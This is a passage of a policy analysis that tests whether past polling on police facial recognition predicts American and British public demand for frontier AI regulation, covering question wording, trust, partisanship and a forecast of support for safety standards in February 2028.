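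### Is AI an issue that decides votes?

Candidates who favour regulation look very popular in polls that ask only about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in late September that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. An earlier survey in Public Citizen's memo put the figure at 76% (71% among Republicans), but its question also gave respondents a reason for the policy, describing a candidate who wanted to regulate AI "because the risks it poses are so large".

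These figures show which side people take, but not how many would change their vote over the issue. Navigator's list of priorities is a better guide to that. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes on the list, far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). The 21% who chose AI were naming it as one of five priorities, so the share of voters who put it first must be well below that.

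Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A Quinnipiac poll that same week had Democrats ahead because of independents, so the size of any Democratic advantage probably depends on whether respondents can answer "neither".

Trump's approval rating on AI is poor, but how poor depends on whether the poll offers a "not sure" option. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. *Trump and AI*, which offered likely voters that option seven weeks before the election, found 19% approving, 52% disapproving and 29% unsure. Even so, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll said neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously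 enough.

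## How well do the facial recognition polls predict that demand?

The facial recognition polls predict fairly well how answers about frontier AI change with the question, but they predict poorly who wants regulation. Each pattern in those polls implies a prediction about public opinion on AI, and recent polls can test most of these predictions.

| Pattern in the facial recognition polls | Prediction for frontier AI | Result so far |
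|---|---|---|
| Wording moves support by up to 20 points or so | Polls on AI rules will disagree by about as much | Borne out |
| People trust the police more than companies | People will trust the government more than AI companies | Contradicted |
| Age divides people more than party | Young and old will disagree about AI more than the parties do | Contradicted |
| Parties move apart once politicians take sides | The party gap will widen after leaders take a position | Borne out, on thin evidence |
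| Alarm fades within a year or two | Demand for rules will slip back after the 2026 incidents | Untested |
| Majorities for rules don't by themselves produce laws | Congress can leave a popular AI law unpassed | Borne out so far |

### Wording

*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults by the American survey company Verasight, found the highest recent support for AI safety rules. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, found less support for a similar rule, and Navigator Research found less still for regulation in general.

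| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before release (Verasight, July 2026) | 89% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 86% |
| Federal power to block a risky system (Verasight, July 2026) | 80% |
| Companies must prove their systems are safe before release (Demand Progress, autumn 2025) | 76% |
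| More regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 66% |

Quinnipiac and Navigator polled within about two weeks of each other and got results 20 points apart. Quinnipiac's question gave safety as a reason for the rules, and Navigator's didn't. In 2018, naming the police as the user raised support for facial recognition by a similar amount, 17 points.

The "unsure" option accounts for some of the spread too. Demand Progress offered it, and 12% chose it. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 86% in its survey and 91% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap between them from 10 points to about 4.

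These comparisons are between different pollsters, so they can't prove that the wording caused the differences. Unlike the facial recognition polls, they show a clear majority for all five proposals. A few words could turn a majority for phone surveillance into a minority, but wording has that effect on AI polls only when the question is about stopping development, as in the AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban.

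### Trust in public bodies

In Pew's 2019 survey, more Americans trusted the police with facial recognition than trusted technology companies. Surveys about AI don't show the same preference for government over companies. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Of those asked, 41% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. Pew's February 2026 survey also found that more people doubted the government than doubted companies.

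British opinion is evenly balanced. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, 58% thought an independent regulator should be responsible for making sure AI is safe, and 58% thought the companies developing it should be. (People could choose more than one.)

The prediction is more accurate for public bodies that resemble the police. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 49% had confidence in the American military to develop AI, compared with 44% for technology companies. People may trust an organisation whose job is clearly to protect them more than they trust "the government", which makes them think of politicians.

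The distrust of companies found in facial recognition polls also appears in polling on AI. Verasight found that 43% thought rules drafted by the AI industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. Steven Kull, director of the Program for Public Consultation (2025), says Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of AI that develops without constraint, which is a plausible explanation for why people who doubt the government still want it to act.

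Trust also seems to be less closely related to support for AI than to support for facial recognition. Support for police use of facial recognition was 51 points higher among Britons who trusted the police completely than among those who didn't trust them at all. Zhang and Dafoe found no detectable relationship between support for developing AI and confidence in companies, governments or international bodies, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they asked about developing AI rather than regulating it, so the result is only suggestive.

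### Age and party

In 2021, Americans under 50 were 12 points less favourable than older Americans towards police use of facial recognition, and the party gap was 5 points. In late May 2026, the age and party gaps on the pace of AI were about equal. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of older adults thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, as did 28% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats.

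By late September, when AP-NORC ran the poll that Labow reports, the party gap was much larger.

| Think AI is moving too quickly | YouGov, late May 2026 | AP-NORC, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 66% | 54% |
| Democrats | 71% | 76% |
| Party gap | −5 | −22 |

Between the two polls, President Trump argued against slowing down, saying China would benefit. Republicans were 12 points less likely to call the pace too fast in the later poll, as one would expect if they were following him. Each poll included a few hundred people from each party, so the margin of error on the change in the gap between the parties is about 8 to 10 points, and the 17-point change is probably real. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and only a repeat by one of them could settle whether the change is real.

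The parties were partly divided before the summer's arguments. In June and July, Republicans were 22 points less likely than Democrats to say the government had done too little about AI. But answers to that question partly reflect views of the government. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which surveyed 5,154 adults in the same weeks, found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation. Polling on facial recognition showed the same pattern in 2021, when the parties disagreed far more about federal standards than about the technology.

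Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but YouGov had found younger adults slightly more relaxed. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 85% of people over 73 thought each AI problem on a list was very important to manage, compared with 40% of people under 38.

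### Fading alarm

Nobody can test this prediction yet, because the latest polls went out only a few months after the incidents. Harris recorded its 9-point fall over 17 months, and 17 months after August 2026 is January 2028.

The summer's incidents may also have caused little alarm that could fade. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share of Americans expecting AI to do them more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. It was no higher in September, after the incidents.

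British demand for rules also grew gradually. The share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% in late 2024, with no single incident to explain it. Support for surveillance jumped after September 2001 and then fell, whereas support for AI rules seems to be climbing slowly, so we can't use the Harris polls to predict how that climb will end.

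### Majorities and laws

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 91% in Quinnipiac's September poll thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The day before those results came out, President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. Few of Trump's own voters had asked for that. In a May poll reported in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing of AI models, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% preferred none. (Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned it.)

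Similarly, proposals to stop states from regulating AI keep coming back in Washington, although the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of likely voters favoured a complete ban on state regulation. Half would let states regulate until Congress does, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

This prediction is easy to get right, because most bills fail regardless of polling. The facial recognition case suggests that governments delay laws for a long time rather than refuse them permanently. In Britain, a majority supported limits on police use in 2019, and the government promised a law in November 2026.

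### Do the same people worry about both?

To find out whether people who dislike facial recognition also want frontier AI regulated, we need a survey that asked the same people about both. The Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes' survey comes closest. In October and November 2024, 3,513 of the 5,650 people it invited from a randomly recruited panel responded. They rated how beneficial and, separately, how concerning they found each of eight uses of AI, including police facial recognition and large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

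Police facial recognition was called beneficial by 91% of respondents and 39% were concerned about it, so at least 30% must have held both views. For language models, 63% saw a benefit and 47% were concerned. Subtracting each person's concern score from their benefit score gives a net benefit between −3 and +3. Facial recognition averaged 1.17, second only to software that looks for cancer in scans, and language models averaged 0.38.

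Liking facial recognition doesn't make people hostile to regulation. Since 91% saw a benefit and 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, at least 63% of the public held both views. That is more than two-thirds of the people who saw a benefit. In April 2025, 53% of Americans favoured AI helping the police identify suspects, for example by facial recognition, and 69% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). At least 22% therefore held both views.

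These sums give the least possible overlap and can't show whether sceptics of facial recognition are keener on rules than its supporters. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the annual British Social Attitudes report, comes closer to answering this by grouping the same respondents by political outlook. It compares the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian.

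| | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Net benefit of large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| More comfortable with AI if there were laws | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |

Groups that are less favorable to facial recognition are also more likely to want laws, but the link is weak. Groups that differ by 0.7 or 0.9 in net benefit differ by 6 or 10 points in wanting laws, or roughly 10 points for each whole point of net benefit. Income and digital skills were more closely related to wanting regulation than politics was.

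The change over time doesn't fit that rate. Between the 2022–23 survey and the 2024 one, the net benefit of facial recognition fell from 1.23 to 1.17. At 10 percentage points per point of net benefit, demand for AI laws should have risen by less than 1 percentage point, but it rose by 10. The earlier survey left out Northern Ireland, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Changing views of police facial recognition therefore explain little of the rise in Britons' demand for AI laws.

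For some groups, opinion on facial recognition is a misleading guide to opinion on language models. Black and Asian respondents were more worried than average about police use of facial recognition (57% and 52%, against 39%), yet 80% of each group thought language models beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. People over 55 were more positive than younger people about facial recognition but less positive about language models. In a single Ipsos sample from February 2026, Britons similarly backed facial recognition vans but were sceptical about AI chatbots.

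There are also signs that a general attitude toward technology underlies opinions on specific uses. Britons who thought technology was making society better saw more net benefit in all eight uses. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, answers depended more on who was responding than on which AI problem the question named, so the groups most worried about surveillance tended to worry about the other problems too. In 2025 Gallup found that 30% of Americans who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. General trust in technology is therefore likely to predict demand for regulation better than an opinion about police cameras does. The full British data are public, so anyone could cross-tabulate the answers to test this.

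Zhang and Dafoe's survey also shows how recent the worry about frontier AI is. Each person rated five problems drawn at random from a list of 13. Surveillance was among those they thought most likely to affect many Americans within ten years. They rated AI systems acting against human values about 7 points less likely, and critical failures, described in the question as able to kill a tenth of humanity, about 5 points below that. They rated those failures as no more important to manage than the other problems, apparently because they thought them unlikely. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

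### A forecast for February 2028

In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards, which in practice would mean mandatory testing. Suppose it repeats the question word for word in February 2028, with no serious incident in between.

The recent incidents may have raised that figure temporarily. If they caused the whole 6-point rise in demand for regulation that Navigator recorded by October, and raised Quinnipiac's figure by as much, Quinnipiac's figure would have been 6 points lower without them.

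It makes more sense to subtract the proportion of the gain that was lost after September 2001, rather than the same number of points. For police powers in general, about three-quarters of the estimated gain had gone after 17 months. Support for scanning faces fell 9 points in the Harris polls, and subtracting that would leave 77%, but the incidents are assumed to have added fewer than 9 points.

86 − (0.75 × 6) = 81.5

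The forecast is about 82%, with a range of 66% to 85%. If a different pollster changes one phrase, the result could be up to 16 points lower, or about 3 points higher if the wording is as favourable as Verasight's.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Forecast instead |
|---|---|---|
| The incidents added 6 points | Support was already rising and they added nothing | 86% or more |
| Three-quarters of the gain fades | Support falls by the full 9 points | 77% |
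| Three-quarters of the gain fades | None of it does, as in the year after the London bombings | 86% |
| No new incident | One has as much effect as the London Bridge attacks | 84–86% |
| The parties keep their present views | Republican support drops by 23 points, as it did for phone surveillance between 2006 and 2013 | 71% |
| The same question | Another pollster changes one phrase | 66–85% |

The figure for a new incident is small because few people are left to persuade. A shift in opinion big enough to raise support from 50% to 57% would raise it from 82% to only 86%. The figure for a party split assumes that Republicans, including those who only lean Republican, are about 45% of adults. A party split is the most worrying way the prediction could fail, because both parties will be choosing presidential candidates in early 2028.

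If the full 9-point fall, the party split and the worst wording all happened together, support would be about 51%. Adding up effects like this is crude, but it suggests that a majority would remain after almost any change seen in the facial recognition polls. The polls also add little to the forecast, since guessing "about the same as now" without having seen them would come within 5 points of the main forecast.

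### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that safety is the reason to let the police use facial recognition but the reason to limit frontier AI. In the facial recognition polls, limits appear to reduce safety, whereas limits on frontier AI would slow progress. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, although 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China is important. A terrorist attack would therefore reduce demand for regulating facial recognition, while an AI accident would increase demand for regulating AI, even if both frightened people equally.

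People can also name the benefits of facial recognition more easily than those of the most capable AI models. In *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, 75% said the technology makes it easier to catch criminals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in early 2026, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one.

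The benefit of police cameras comes from a public body, which voters can influence through elections. They have no such influence over an AI company, so a law may be the only control they can imagine. This would explain why people who doubt the government's competence still ask it to regulate AI.

The worst outcomes that experts warn about remain hypothetical, though people are familiar with some of AI's lesser harms. In the British survey, 61% said they had come across false information online and 58% financial scams that might have involved AI, though at least a fifth couldn't tell whether AI was involved. People's views on the gravest risks come from news and argument, and one real disaster could change them much faster than any shift in the Harris polls.

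Many people may not connect facial recognition with AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), in its fuller report on the 2018 survey, found that most Americans didn't think Facebook's photo tagging, which then worked by recognising faces, used AI.

### Nuclear power, social media and modified food

Other technologies are closer to frontier AI in some ways. The best argument for using facial recognition anyway is its long record, which covers an attack, several scandals, changes of president and a range of laws. The lessons about wording and "not sure" options apply to polls on any subject.

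Nuclear power is the better comparison for an AI catastrophe. Companies run many reactors, the worst accidents are rare, and an operator needs the government's permission before starting a reactor. The MONITOR Act would require AI developers to get roughly similar permission. People also object to living near reactors and data centres. In September, 72% of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March.

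Nuclear accidents changed policy quickly, and the changes lasted. The American regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Germany's government had just extended the life of its reactors when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011. It reversed the decision within months, and the last reactor closed in 2023. This is a counterexample to the pattern we would expect from facial recognition alone, in which alarm fades before a law passes. But nuclear power differs from AI because people had seen what atomic bombs could do before the first power station opened, and they don't use reactors directly. Four in ten Britons had already used a language model by late 2024, and people who use a product every day may be slower to turn against it.

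Genetically modified food resembles frontier AI in a different way, since companies make it and the public has to rely on experts to judge risks it can't see. Zhang and Dafoe review research showing that people who trust scientists and regulators accept the food more readily, while those who distrust the food industry oppose it. They expected to find the same pattern for AI but didn't, which is a reason to be careful with this comparison too.

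Social media is the better comparison for AI companies and everyday use of AI. Hundreds of millions of people use and like the products but distrust the firms behind them. In 2018 more than four in ten Americans had no confidence in Facebook to develop AI. That survey came weeks after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of Facebook users' data, but Zhang and Dafoe's pilot had found the same distrust a year earlier. Here, too, the incident seems to have confirmed an opinion people already held.

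Social media fits the American pattern of broad unease and little federal law. One reason is that Republicans and Democrats want different things from regulation. Republicans complain that platforms remove too much content, and Democrats that they remove too little. The parties aren't yet divided in that way over AI safety testing. In Australia, both main parties agreed on the harm and supported a law barring under-16s from holding social media accounts. Parliament passed it in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill.
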